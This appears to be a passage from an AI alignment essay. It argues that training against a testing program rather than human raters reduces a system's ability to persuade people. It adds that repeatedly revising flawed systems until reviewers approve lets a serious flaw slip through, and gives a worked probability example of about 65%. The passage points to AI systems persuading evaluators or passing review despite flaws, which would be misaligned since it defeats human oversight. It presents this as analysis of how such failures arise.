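A model of a testing program may still be less dangerous than a model of a person, because it doesn't help a system persuade anyone. Training with a testing program instead of raters also keeps people's judgement more independent, so their approval of the finished system is better evidence that the system is good.

That advantage shrinks if developers keep revising the system until people approve. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than training directly on approval, but it works in the same direction. Suppose every version has a serious flaw, and reviewers miss it 10% of the time. If the developers replace each rejected version with another flawed one and the reviews are independent, the chance that one of the first ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.
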